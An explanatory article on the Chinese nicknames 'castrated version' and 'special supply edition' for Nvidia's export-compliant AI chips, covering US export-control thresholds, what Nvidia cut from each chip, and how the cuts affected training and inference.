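# "Castrated" and "special supply": the Chinese labels for Nvidia's export-compliant chips

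## What do "castrated version" and "special supply edition" mean, and who uses the labels?

"Castrated version" and "special supply edition" are Chinese nicknames for the weaker chips that Nvidia, the US chip company, designs for sale in China. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted exports of Nvidia's most powerful chips to Chinese customers. Nvidia has usually responded by designing export-compliant chips, which stay below the US limits in force when they launch. The label 阉割版 (yāngē bǎn, "castrated version") refers to what Nvidia removed from the chip, and 特供版 (tègōng bǎn, "special supply edition") refers to the buyers it is for. Chinese technology writers and internet users use both labels, which often appear in the same article.

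### What the chips do

The chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first built GPUs to draw video game images, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. AI models also need that kind of arithmetic, in far larger amounts.

Companies use GPUs for two jobs. One is training, which means building a model. The chips process an enormous quantity of text or images, compare the model's predictions with the data, and adjust the model's internal numbers a little each time. No single chip can train a large model in a reasonable time, so engineers divide the work among hundreds or thousands of chips, which have to exchange results constantly. If the links between them are slow, the chips sit idle. Peter Clarke's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* gives this as the reason link speed became a key test in the 2022 rules. Engineers call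 that speed interconnect bandwidth, and Nvidia's own link between chips is NVLink.

Inference means running a finished model to answer users. It usually needs less computing power than training. But a chatbot produces its answer one word or part of a word at a time, and at each step the chip has to read the model's numbers from memory again. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads from and writes to its memory, can therefore matter more for inference than arithmetic speed.

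Chinese writers use the same two labels regardless of which of a chip's abilities were reduced. Nvidia reduced link speed in the A800 and mostly computing power in the H20.

### The rules and the chips that followed

The US Commerce Department's first limits, issued on 7 October 2022, cut Chinese customers off from the A100, then a standard chip for AI work, and its successor, the H100. A month later, Nvidia confirmed that it was selling a version of the A100 with slower links, the A800, in China, as Ni Hao (倪浩, 2022) reported in *规避美对华管制措施,美国芯片制造商英伟达在华推新芯片* for the state-run *Global Times*. The H800, a modified H100, followed in March 2023, according to TechHQ's *Nvidia unveils H200, and three more chips tailored for China*.

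On 17 October 2023 the US government tightened the limits, and the A800 and H800 no longer complied. Nvidia then prepared the H20 and two smaller chips, the L20 and L2, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Readying H20 AI GPU for Chinese Market*. At the end of December, Nvidia listed a reduced-performance gaming card, the RTX 4090D, on its Chinese website.

The third round came in April 2025, when US officials told Nvidia it needed an export licence for the H20. In *英伟达拟推降级版H20芯片维系中国市场*, published on the *Global Times* website Huanqiu, Chen (陈, 2025) reported that Nvidia was preparing a still weaker H20 in response. The Taiwanese hardware site KOC reported in *連降規版都不給你用!NVIDIA 全面停止中國 RTX 5090D 顯卡出貨* that the new limits had also ended supplies of the RTX 5090D, the next gaming card for China. Two weeks after Chen's report, Zhen Xiang (甄翔, 2025), in *英媒：符合美国监管要求背景下,英伟达拟再推“中国特供”芯片*, relayed a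 Reuters story about a cheaper chip on Nvidia's newer Blackwell design. By then, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that the H20's older design could not be modified further.

Since then the pattern has been less regular. In July 2025 Washington lifted the H20 ban, according to the German broadcaster DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*, and Nvidia announced a new RTX PRO chip for China. In September China's internet regulator barred ByteDance and other large companies from buying the RTX Pro 6000D, according to Crouse's *Huang ‘Disappointed’ as Chinese Government Restricts Use of Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Develops China-Focused Blackwell AI Chip* (2025) describes the B30A, which Nvidia was developing at the time and which had about half the computing power of its B300. In November the White House told other parts of the government that it would not allow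 the chip's sale, according to Qianer Liu's *美国将阻止英伟达向中国销售性能缩减版AI芯片* (2025), a bilingual copy of a story from the US technology outlet The Information.

A month later President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the full version of the H200, an older chip, as Ni and Ding (倪、丁, 2025) wrote in *美方政策出现转向,中方强调互利共赢,美国批准高性能芯片对华出口*. But in November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company no longer supplied the H200 to China, according to the Chinese service of the Russian state agency Sputnik in *英伟达临时CEO：英伟达不再向中国供应H200人工智能芯片* (2026).

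### Where the two words come from

The verb 阉割 means "to castrate". In everyday Chinese, 阉割版 ("castrated version") is slang for any product with functions or content deliberately removed, whether or not export controls are the reason. It can describe a cheaper phone without the best camera, a version of a program with fewer features, or a film with scenes cut by censors. Writing for Tencent Technology in November 2023, Zhang Shujia called castration the "more commonly used term" for disabling part of a chip late in production, and applied it to Intel's F-series processors, which Intel sells with the built-in graphics unit switched off.

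Zhang treats the metaphor as a nearly literal description of the factory process. Workers take partly made chips, irreversibly cut selected circuits with a laser or block connections in the layer that joins the chip to its memory, and package the result under a new name. Zhang inferred that Nvidia had turned unfinished H800s into H20s this way, mainly because the H20 appeared too soon after the October 2023 rules to be a new design. That inference is informed guesswork, but Zhang's account still shows fairly clearly how Chinese hardware writers use the word.

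English-speaking programmers have a near equivalent in *crippleware*. The Jargon File, a long-running glossary of hacker slang, applies the term to hardware as well as software and gives the example of Intel's 486SX, a standard 486DX processor without a working mathematics unit. Intel wanted to sell customers a more expensive part later, whereas Nvidia's Chinese customers could not legally buy such an upgrade. In consumer slang, 阉割版 is a complaint about a stingy manufacturer, but Nvidia was lobbying to sell the better product and the US government was preventing it.

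特供, short for "special supply", was by contrast originally a sign of privilege. For decades it referred to the superior food, cigarettes and liquor that the Chinese state set aside for senior officials. Sellers later applied the word to products for a particular market or group of buyers, and in that sense it can be quite neutral. When it refers to Nvidia's chips, however, it can be ironic, because the buyers singled out for special supply get worse goods. They do not necessarily pay less for them. The RTX 4090D went on sale at 12,999 yuan, the same as the full RTX 4090's launch price in China, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's Cut-Down GeForce RTX 4090D For China Is Now Official*. It is hard to judge how many writers intend the irony, because it depends on the reader remembering the older meaning and none of the Chinese articles discussed here spells it out.

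### A dated record of usage

The "special supply" label was still in use in the second half of 2026. Sina's *英伟达否认年底前推出中国特供AI芯片* (2026), a story from the technology site ITHome (IT之家), uses "China special supply AI chip" in its headline for a product that Nvidia denied planning. Two months later, the technology outlet Zimubang (字母榜) used the label in *2300多亿抢工作站显卡，大厂等它来救急* (2026), an article on Chinese demand for the RTX PRO 5500 workstation card. The table lists both articles with earlier examples.

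| Date | Where | Chip | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2022 | State media: Ni | A800 | Neither label; 新型先进芯片 ("new advanced chip") |
| Nov 2023 | Technology press: Zhang | H20 | "Castrated" and "special supply", in machine translation |
| Dec 2023 | Chiphell forum, via HotHardware | RTX 4090D | "Castrated", in English translation |
| After April 2025 | Taiwanese technology press: *連降規版都不給你用!* | RTX 5090D | 中國特供版 ("China special supply edition") and 閹割 ("castrated") |
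| May 2025 | State media: Chen | Weaker H20 | 降级版 ("downgraded version") |
| May 2025 | State media: Zhen | Planned Blackwell chip | "中国特供" ("China special supply") in the headline, 降级版 in the text |
| Nov 2025 | Unofficial translation of Liu | B30A and H20 | 阉割版 for the B30A, 中国特供版 for the H20 |
| Dec 2025 | State media: Ni and Ding | H20 | 减配版 ("reduced-specification version") |
| Aug 2026 | Technology press: Sina | Chip that Nvidia denied planning | 中国特供 ("China special supply") |
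| Oct 2026 | Technology press: Zimubang | RTX PRO 5500 | "特供版" ("special supply edition"), in quotation marks |

These ten examples don't show how often each label is used, and there appears to be no published count, so nobody can say with confidence which is more common or whether usage has risen or fallen. The first chip called "castrated" in these examples dates from a year after the A800 went on sale, and forum users may well have applied the word to the A800 or H800 before then.

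The English version of Zhang's article on the brokerage Futu's news site is a machine translation. Its word "castrated" almost certainly translates 阉割, but the translation doesn't show whether Zhang wrote the full label 阉割版 or only the verb.

Among hardware enthusiasts, "castrate" can be ordinary technical shorthand, without much anger in it. Shortly before the RTX 4090D came out, a reviewer on the Chinese hardware forum Chiphell wrote that "only the Tensor core has been castrated" and that gaming performance was unchanged. (Tensor cores are the parts of a GPU that specialise in AI arithmetic.) This was wrong, since HotHardware found that Nvidia had also reduced the general-purpose and ray-tracing cores, but the reviewer was trying to reassure gamers that they had lost nothing they would miss.

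The translation of Liu's article supports the same conclusion. The unnamed translator used 阉割版 where Liu had written of a "scaled-down version" that was 30% to 50% less powerful. Elsewhere the translator rendered similar English phrases as 性能缩减版 ("reduced-performance version") and 降级版本 ("downgraded version"), apparently treating all three terms as interchangeable. The harsher word came from the translator, not from Liu or from Trump, whose remarks Liu was paraphrasing.

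*Global Times* and its website used milder terms. None of their four articles in the table contains 阉割, and Zhen's headline put "China special supply" in quotation marks. Four articles are too few to establish an editorial policy, but they suggest that forums and technology writers use the castration metaphor more than official outlets do. Official outlets criticized the chips in other terms. In August 2025, for example, an account with links to the state broadcaster CCTV described the H20 as "neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe", as quoted in Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025).

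Zimubang used the special supply label most loosely. The RTX PRO 5500 is not a China-only product, and the article gives a worldwide production figure. Zimubang said only that the card looked very much like a "special supply edition" that Huang had built to pass review (过审) for big Chinese companies short of chips. The joke plays on export review and censorship, because Chinese internet users know 过审 as the term for a post or film getting past the censor. By this point, a chip could be compared to a special supply edition just because it was the one Chinese companies could buy.

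The labels are also used outside the mainland. The Taiwanese site KOC used both labels for the RTX 5090D, although its article on the earlier RTX 4090D, *中國特製版 NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090D 顯卡正式推出,售價一樣但規格變差*, used the blander 中國特製版 ("specially made for China").

### How English speakers describe the same chips

English-language journalists have been nearly as blunt. Clarke's headline had Nvidia "hobbling" the A100, and a year later the Chinese business publication Caixin ran a Bloomberg story in English about the RTX 4090D, *Nvidia’s China Customers to Get Hobbled Version of Gaming Chip* (2023). Enthusiasts prefer "gimped". Tom's Hardware ran the headline *Nvidia Gimps H100 Hopper GPU to Sell as H800 to China*, and TechPowerUp applied the word to the A800 but called the later chips "compliantly weakened". To hobble an animal is to tie its legs together, and "gimp" is an offensive word for a lame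 person, so the image of bodily damage is not peculiar to Chinese. Castration is a cruder image and, unlike a hobble, it is permanent, which suits Zhang's account of circuits that nobody can reconnect. That difference may not mean much, given how casually the Chiphell reviewer used the word.

Nvidia describes the chips by their compliance with US export rules and leaves out the comparison with the original chips. In 2022 a spokesperson told Reuters that the A800 met the US government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", and in July 2025 Nvidia announced its RTX PRO chip for China as "fully compliant". Resellers were even more discreet. In a product guide for the A800, Lenovo Press promised "outstanding acceleration" to customers in China, Hong Kong and Macau, while noting that the A100 was not available there.

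特供 is arguably the more distinctively Chinese of the two labels. Journalists writing in English say "China-specific" or "China-focused", which convey the geography but not the association with privilege. Translations tend to lose that association too. The machine translation of Zhang's article sometimes calls the special supply chips a "special edition", which suggests a collector's item. A Chinese commentary translated in ChinaTalk's *H200s Sale* refers to the H20 as "the specially downgraded version for China", which could translate either label or both.

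The word also implies that nobody else gets the goods, which has not always been true. After the October 2023 rules shut the A800 out of China, Nvidia promoted a workstation version of it to North American buyers, according to CRN's *Nvidia Revs North American Channel To Sell Workstation Version Of Banned-In-China A800*. The company said it had intended to offer that version more widely "regardless of what happened to China".

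## What did Nvidia cut from each chip to meet the US rules?

Nvidia cut something different each time because the US government kept changing what it measured. The 2022 rule limited the speed of the links between chips, so Nvidia slowed the links. The 2023 rule limited computing power instead, so Nvidia reduced that and restored the links to full speed. In 2025 the government turned to memory bandwidth, which neither earlier rule had covered.

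The table compares each chip for China with the original version. It gives computing power as total processing performance (TPP), the US government's measure, which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. The B30A row contains estimates because Nvidia had not finalized the design.

| Chip for China | Original | TPP | NVLink | Memory |
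|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | 4,992, unchanged | 600 → 400 GB/s | Unchanged |
| H800 | H100 | About 15,800, unchanged | 900 → 400 GB/s | Unchanged |
| H20 | H100 | About 15,800 → 2,368 | 900 GB/s, unchanged | 80 → 96 GB; 3.35 → 4.0 TB/s |
| RTX 4090D | RTX 4090 | About 5,286 → 4,700 | None on either card | Unchanged |
| B30A (planned) | B300 | Half, or roughly 15,000 to 30,000 | Yes, speed not reported | 288 → 144 GB |

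### The 2022 rule and the slower links

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, set the first limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule covered a chip only if it exchanged data with other chips, not counting memory, at 600 GB/s or more and also scored at least 4,800 on an early version of TPP.

The A100 only just met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its NVLink speed is exactly 600 GB/s. Nvidia could have brought either number below its limit, and it chose to reduce the NVLink speed. The A800 has the A100's full computing power, but its NVLink runs at 400 GB/s. The 600 GB/s limit applied to the combined speed of all a chip's connections, including the one to the rest of the server, which may be part of the reason Nvidia left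 so much margin.

The rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the forbidden speed, so a software lock that customers could remove would not have been enough. This explains why Nvidia assured Reuters that nobody could reprogram the A800.

Nvidia slowed the H100's NVLink connection in the same way to make the H800. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the H800's NVLink speed as 400 GB/s, down from 900. The paper is by engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who trained a model on 2,048 H800s, and is a better source than early press reports, which wrongly put the speed at about 300 GB/s. The 400 and 900 figures add the two directions of traffic together, so an H800 can send 200 GB/s and receive 200 GB/s.

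Zhao and colleagues report a second cut, to double-precision arithmetic (calculations on 64-bit numbers). Scientists need that precision to simulate weather or nuclear explosions, but AI developers mostly train models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so the cut affected them little. They attribute the cut to "regulatory compliance" without naming a rule. The 2022 test for chips had no separate double-precision limit, so a more likely reason is the restriction on supercomputers that the US government introduced at the same time, which defined a supercomputer partly by its double-precision speed.

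Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s to China, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, which called the two-part test a loophole.

### How the 2023 rule measures computing power

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the interconnect test. The bureau wanted to control chips that fell below the 2022 limits but "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", as quoted in the trade publication Export Compliance Daily. Removing the test also affected other companies. SemiAnalysis listed Intel's Gaudi 2 and AMD's MI250X among the newly blocked chips.

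The formula for computing power is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that a chip can perform per second. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Most of the arithmetic in an AI model consists of these operations. Manufacturers count each one as two operations in their data sheets, which is why the formula includes a 2. The formula therefore gives the same result as multiplying the data sheet's figure for trillions of operations per second by the bit length.

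Multiplying by the bit length puts different number formats on the same scale. A chip can usually perform twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. In the rule's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with either 600 trillion 8-bit operations or 300 trillion 16-bit operations. If the formats give different results, the highest counts. Exporters must also leave out sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and can double the advertised speed.

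Companies could easily have got around a limit on TPP alone by using a larger number of smaller chips, and the law firm Baker McKenzie describes the 2023 changes as a response to that workaround. To prevent it, the bureau added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. If Nvidia had split the A100 into three equal chips, each would have had a TPP of only 1,664, but also a third of the A100's 826 mm² area, so the density would still have been about 6.0. Only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area, so a manufacturer can't lower the density by attaching a large piece of older, cheaper silicon.

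The rule controls a data centre chip if it meets any of these tests:

- TPP of 4,800 or more, at any density
- TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more
- TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 up to 5.92

Under the third test, a chip with a TPP of 2,400 would need an area of more than 1,500 mm² to keep its density below 1.6. Factories can't make a single piece of silicon, called a die, much larger than about 850 mm², so a TPP of 2,400 was in effect the upper limit for a data centre chip built on one die.

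### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just under that ceiling. The chip performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 148 × 16 = 2,368, or 1.3% below 2,400. Its die is 814 mm², the same size as the H100's, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9, below 3.2.

The die had to be large because a chip with a TPP of 2,368 must measure more than 740 mm² to keep its density under 3.2. A smaller chip with the same computing power would have been cheaper to make, but Nvidia would have needed a licence to sell it to China. Nvidia therefore had good reason to start from a big, powerful design and switch much of it off.

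The H20 has about 15% of the H100's peak computing power. But the 2023 rule no longer limited the speed of links between chips and did not limit memory, so Nvidia did not have to cut either. The H20 has the H100's full NVLink speed of 900 GB/s, more than twice the H800's. It also has more memory than the H100, 96 GB against 80 GB, and reads it faster, at 4.0 TB/s against 3.35 TB/s. The faster memory made the chip well suited to inference.

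Nvidia's two smaller chips from the same period appear to have been designed around other thresholds in the rule. According to specifications that circulated in November 2023, the L20 had a TPP of about 1,912 and a density of about 3.1, just below the 3.2 threshold. The L2 was denser, but its TPP was about 1,544, below the 1,600 at which the density limits start to apply.

### The RTX 4090D

The RTX 4090D, a gaming card, needed a much smaller cut. The original RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,286, so Nvidia had to remove a little over 9% of its computing power to get below 4,800. It removed 11%, reducing the number of CUDA cores, Nvidia's name for its general-purpose arithmetic units, from 16,384 to 14,592 and the number of tensor cores from 512 to 456. At the same clock speed, that gives a TPP of about 4,700.

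The density limits did not apply to the card because a note in the 2023 rule exempts chips that the manufacturer does not design or market for data centres, as long as their TPP is below 4,800. Without that exemption, the limits would have blocked it. Its die measures about 609 mm², which gives a density of about 7.7, well above the limit of 5.92. A gaming card could therefore have twice the H20's TPP and still be legal to export.

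The Bureau of Industry and Security also created a new licence exception, called Notified Advanced Computing, that might have covered the full RTX 4090. Gaming chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more could qualify for the exception, which requires exporters to notify the government, but Nvidia made a slower card instead.

### How Nvidia disables circuits

Nvidia has not explained how it turned the H100 design into the H20. Zhang's theory that Nvidia disabled circuits on unfinished H800s is an inference.

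According to *NVIDIA Blackwell B30A being prepped for China*, on the hardware site TweakTown, the H20 has 41% fewer CUDA cores than the H100. If that is right, switching off those cores alone would leave the chip with about 580 trillion operations per second and a total processing performance (TPP) above 9,000, almost four times the limit. Nvidia must therefore also have slowed the AI arithmetic in the remaining cores to about a quarter of its normal speed.

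The memory figures are also consistent with the first H20s having begun as H800s. The H100's design has room for six stacks of memory, though Nvidia normally uses five. Six stacks of the same memory would provide 96 GB and about 4.0 TB/s, which matches the H20. Nvidia attaches the memory late in production, so it could have added a sixth stack to an unfinished H800, but could hardly have added one to an H800 that had already left the factory. This evidence doesn't prove that the first H20s began as H800s, since Nvidia could equally have made new dies from the same design.

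Chipmakers routinely disable parts of a chip. Few large dies are made without a defect, so they switch off the faulty sections, often by blowing microscopic fuses, and sell the chips. Even the standard RTX 4090 uses only 16,384 of the 18,432 CUDA cores on its die.

Nvidia can also slow a chip's AI arithmetic without removing any cores. The RTX 5090D has the same 21,760 CUDA cores as the RTX 5090, but Nvidia advertised it at 2,375 trillion AI operations per second, compared with 3,352 trillion for the RTX 5090. Those figures are for 4-bit numbers and include sparsity. Halving them to remove the effect of sparsity and multiplying by four gives a TPP of 6,704 for the RTX 5090 and 4,750 for the RTX 5090D, again just under 4,800.

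### The 2025 limit on memory bandwidth

The H20 met the published limits until the US government added another in April 2025. NVIDIA (2025) disclosed in a filing to US regulators that the new licence requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer in China. NVIDIA took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments as demand fell.

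The filing gives no numerical limits, but Intel gave its Chinese clients figures for its own chips, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Sun Malaysia's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients*. A chip needed a licence if it had memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 GB/s, input and output bandwidth of at least 1,100 GB/s, or a combined total of at least 1,700 GB/s. The H20's 900 GB/s NVLink was within the input and output limit. The chip now required a licence because its memory bandwidth, which Nvidia had improved for Chinese buyers, was about 4,000 GB/s, nearly three times the memory limit.

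The memory limit is also why supplies of the RTX 5090D ended. Nvidia had reduced that card's AI computing speed but left its memory bandwidth at 1,792 GB/s.

Nvidia's later cards are just within the limit. Tom's Hardware reported a memory bandwidth of about 1,398 GB/s for the RTX 6000D, the card for China that Beijing told large companies not to buy. 中华网's *84GB GDDR7！英伟达RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell专业显卡登场* (2026) gives the same figure for the RTX PRO 5500, which Nvidia launched in September 2026. The article mentions neither export limits nor a Chinese edition, but it is unlikely to be a coincidence that both cards are 2 GB/s below the limit.

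Nvidia also seems to have designed the RTX PRO 5500 to stay under the bandwidth limit. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia built a 600 W workstation monster with 84 GB of memory*, was puzzled by its 416-bit memory bus, the set of connections between the chip and its memory. With memory as fast as the RTX 5090's, a bus that wide would carry 1,456 GB/s, which is over the limit. Nvidia seems to have run the memory about 4% slower.

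It is less clear whether the card also passes the 2023 test. It has as many CUDA cores as the RTX 5090 (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*). At the RTX 5090's full speed, its TPP would be about 6,700. Nvidia may have slowed its AI arithmetic, as it did on the RTX 5090D, but the core count and memory bandwidth aren't enough to tell whether the card passes.

### The B30A

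The B30A was different because Nvidia did not design it to fit under the published limits. The main source is Reuters' *Nvidia working on new AI chip for China that outperforms the H20* (2025), based on two people briefed on the plan. The B30A would have had one die instead of the two joined in Nvidia's flagship B300, giving it about half the computing power. It would have had fast memory and NVLink, but the specifications were not final.

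The B30A, as half a B300, would still have been a very powerful chip. TweakTown gives the B300 a speed of 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers. Half that speed, multiplied by four, gives a TPP of 30,000, or 15,000 if TweakTown's figure includes sparsity. Both results are more than three times the 4,800 limit and at least six times the H20's TPP. The market research firm Jon Peddie Research described the B30A as a chip for training and the RTX 6000D as one for inference.

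Nvidia also might not have had to disable anything to make the B30A. Tom's Hardware noted that a chip of this kind had previously been rumoured under the name B300A, for sale in all markets. The article also said the B30A would still meet US export controls, but that claim does not fit the thresholds in the 2023 rule. Reuters described US approval as far from guaranteed.

Nvidia therefore needed the US government to make an exception or change its policy. Asked about the new chip in August 2025, Jensen Huang said, "It's up to, of course, the United States government" (Fortune, 2025). Three months later, the White House decided against it.

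## How much did the cuts matter in use?

The effect of the cuts ranged from barely noticeable to severe, depending on the task. The RTX 4090D ran games about 6% slower than the original RTX 4090. The slower links on the A800 and H800 mattered only when chips worked together, and good engineers could design around much of the loss. The H20 could in principle generate text for a few users slightly faster than an H100, but it was much slower at training and at processing long prompts.

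### The A800 and the 70% claim

The Chinese hardware site MyDrivers said the A800 ran at 70% of the A100's speed and described the chip's limits as "castration". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Chinese A800 GPU's Performance Revealed* repeated the claim and estimated the A800's specifications by multiplying the A100's by 0.7, with question marks beside many of the results. For example, the A100's 624 trillion 16-bit operations per second (with sparsity) became 437 trillion.

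Those estimates are wrong, because Nvidia did not reduce the A100's peak computing power. MyDrivers may have got the 70% from the link speed, since 400 GB/s is 67% of 600 GB/s, but that is a guess. Tom's Hardware did not describe any test behind the number.

A slower link between chips makes no difference when a job fits on one chip. It matters when engineers split a model between chips, especially with tensor parallelism, in which each chip holds a slice of every layer. The chips have to combine their partial results before they can start the next layer. *Synergistic Tensor and Pipeline Parallelism* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found that this communication took 27.5% of the time when eight chips shared the work on a text of 6,144 tokens (words or parts of words). The paper's main experiments used up to 32 A800s.

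That share allows a rough estimate of how much the cap slowed the A800. Links running at 600 GB/s instead of 400 would cut its communication time by a third and its total time by about 9%, so the A800 would run at about 91% of the A100's speed. Its speed would fall to 70% of the A100's only if it spent 90% of its time communicating. Software can reduce the loss. Qi and colleagues scheduled other calculations while data was in transit and trained language models up to 12% faster than with existing methods.

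### DeepSeek's training on H800s

The best-documented use of the H800 is the training of DeepSeek-V3, a language model that DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that training took a total of 2.788 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for one hour) on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, this would cost $5.576 million.

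This widely quoted cost is an estimate of what it would cost to rent the chips for the final training run. DeepSeek stated that the figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments. It also excludes salaries and the price of buying a cluster.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people doubted the figures, but they are at least consistent with each other. Zhao and colleagues later reported that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, the model's 14.8 trillion tokens of training text would take 54 days. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million GPU hours for this stage, which also comes to 54 days on 2,048 chips. Both numbers are DeepSeek's own, but *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas for training compute and estimated a similar total of about 2.5 million hours.

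DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, but it uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Many of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, and the model picks eight of them for each token. The experts are on different chips, so the chips constantly have to send tokens to one another. Without countermeasures, they would have spent about as long communicating as calculating. DeepSeek's engineers made several choices to avoid this:

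- They did not use tensor parallelism in training, because it was inefficient with the H800's reduced NVLink speed.
- They wrote a schedule called DualPipe, which lets a chip calculate with one batch of data while another batch is in transit.
- They restricted each token to experts in at most four servers. A token crosses the network to each server once, and NVLink then carries it to the right chips inside. Even after the cut, NVLink was about four times as fast as each chip's network connection.
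- They gave every eight-chip server eight fast network cards to make up for some of the lost NVLink speed.

These measures used some computing power. During training, up to 20 of each H800's 132 processing blocks handled communication instead of the model's arithmetic. Chips with full-speed links also have to communicate, so the cap does not account for all of that. Overall, Zhao and colleagues measured the H800 running at 39% or 44% of its peak 16-bit speed, depending on how they counted the operations. Those percentages somewhat overstate how efficiently the chips were used, because DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format.

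Despite the H800's slower links, DeepSeek's skilled team trained a model that the company rated as comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models at the time. Other Chinese companies also trained on H800s. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2,016 H800s for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 and 512 for MiniMax-M1.

The number of hours the cap added is much harder to estimate, because there appears to be no published account of the same training run on H100s. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on H100s, 11 times as many hours as DeepSeek-V3, but that difference mostly reflects the models' designs. Llama uses all its parameters for every token and needs about ten times as much arithmetic per token.

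DeepSeek's success also doesn't show that export controls had no effect. According to Zhao and colleagues, the cluster's network design allowed up to 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number to just over 2,000. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

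### Why an H20 can write text faster than an H100

The H20 has about 15% of the H100's peak computing power. Yet *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, SemiAnalysis, 2023) reported that it was over 20% faster than the H100 at language-model inference. Both figures can be right, because the 15% figure doesn't account for memory and inference involves two very different kinds of work.

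The chip can process all the tokens in a user's prompt together. It uses each parameter it fetches from memory for thousands of tokens, so calculating speed is usually the limit. When the chip generates the answer, it does only one multiplication and one addition with each parameter it fetches, so memory bandwidth is usually the limit.

The parameters of a model that uses all 70 billion of them for every token take up 70 GB when stored as 8-bit numbers, which fits on either chip. The table shows the shortest possible time for each step with this model, calculated from the chips' peak 8-bit speeds and rated memory bandwidths.

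| Step | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the parameters once (70 GB) | 20.9 ms | 17.5 ms |
| Arithmetic for one new token (140 billion operations) | 0.07 ms | 0.47 ms |
| Arithmetic for a 4,000-token prompt (560 trillion operations) | 0.28 s | 1.89 s |

A chip can fetch data and calculate at the same time, so the slower task limits its speed. For a single user, the H20 can generate up to 57 tokens a second and the H100 up to 48, a 19% lead that matches the H20's lead in memory bandwidth. The H20 takes almost seven times as long to do the arithmetic, but that doesn't slow it down here because its arithmetic units are still idle about 97% of the time. With the long prompt, the H20's user waits 1.6 seconds longer for the answer to begin.

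Patel and colleagues published their figure before the H20 entered mass production, so they probably projected it rather than measured it. The H20's larger memory may be why they expected a lead slightly above 19%.

The H20's lead disappears when a chip serves many users. The chip can fetch each parameter once and use it for everyone's next token, so the arithmetic grows with the number of users while the fetching stays the same. In this example, arithmetic becomes the H20's limit at 37 simultaneous requests, and the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44. The H100 reaches its own arithmetic limit at about 295 requests, when it is 6.7 times as fast as the H20. These numbers ignore the memory each conversation takes up, and in practice a chip may run out of memory before it reaches these request counts.

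*How Much Parallelism Is "Free"?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this behaviour on H20s at Tencent. When a standard layer processed one token at a time, the memory was busy and the arithmetic units were mostly idle. Adding more tokens barely slowed the chip until the arithmetic took as long as the memory access. This happened at roughly the number of tokens predicted from the chip's ratio of computing power to memory bandwidth. The prediction was less accurate for mixture-of-experts layers, where software details mattered more.

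Real systems don't reach the speeds in the table. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) reports tests in which H20s reached 81% of their rated memory bandwidth and 89% of their peak 8-bit computing speed. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Josef Chen, 2026) found that an H100 used only 27% of its memory bandwidth when it ran small models for one request at a time. For a single user, the software may matter more than the 19% difference in bandwidth between the H20 and the H100.

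### Published H20 measurements

In September 2025, engineers at Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, reported in *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) that each server of eight H20s running DeepSeek-R1 processed 16,500 input tokens a second and generated 5,700 output tokens a second, with prompts of 4,096 tokens. A few months earlier, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) had reported 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens a second for servers of eight H100s running a DeepSeek model.

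The H100 servers were therefore about 3.2 times as fast at reading and 3.9 times as fast at writing. The ratios are rough because the H100 test used shorter prompts and a different arrangement of servers. Still, they are good evidence that the H20's advantage for a single user does not carry over to a busy service.

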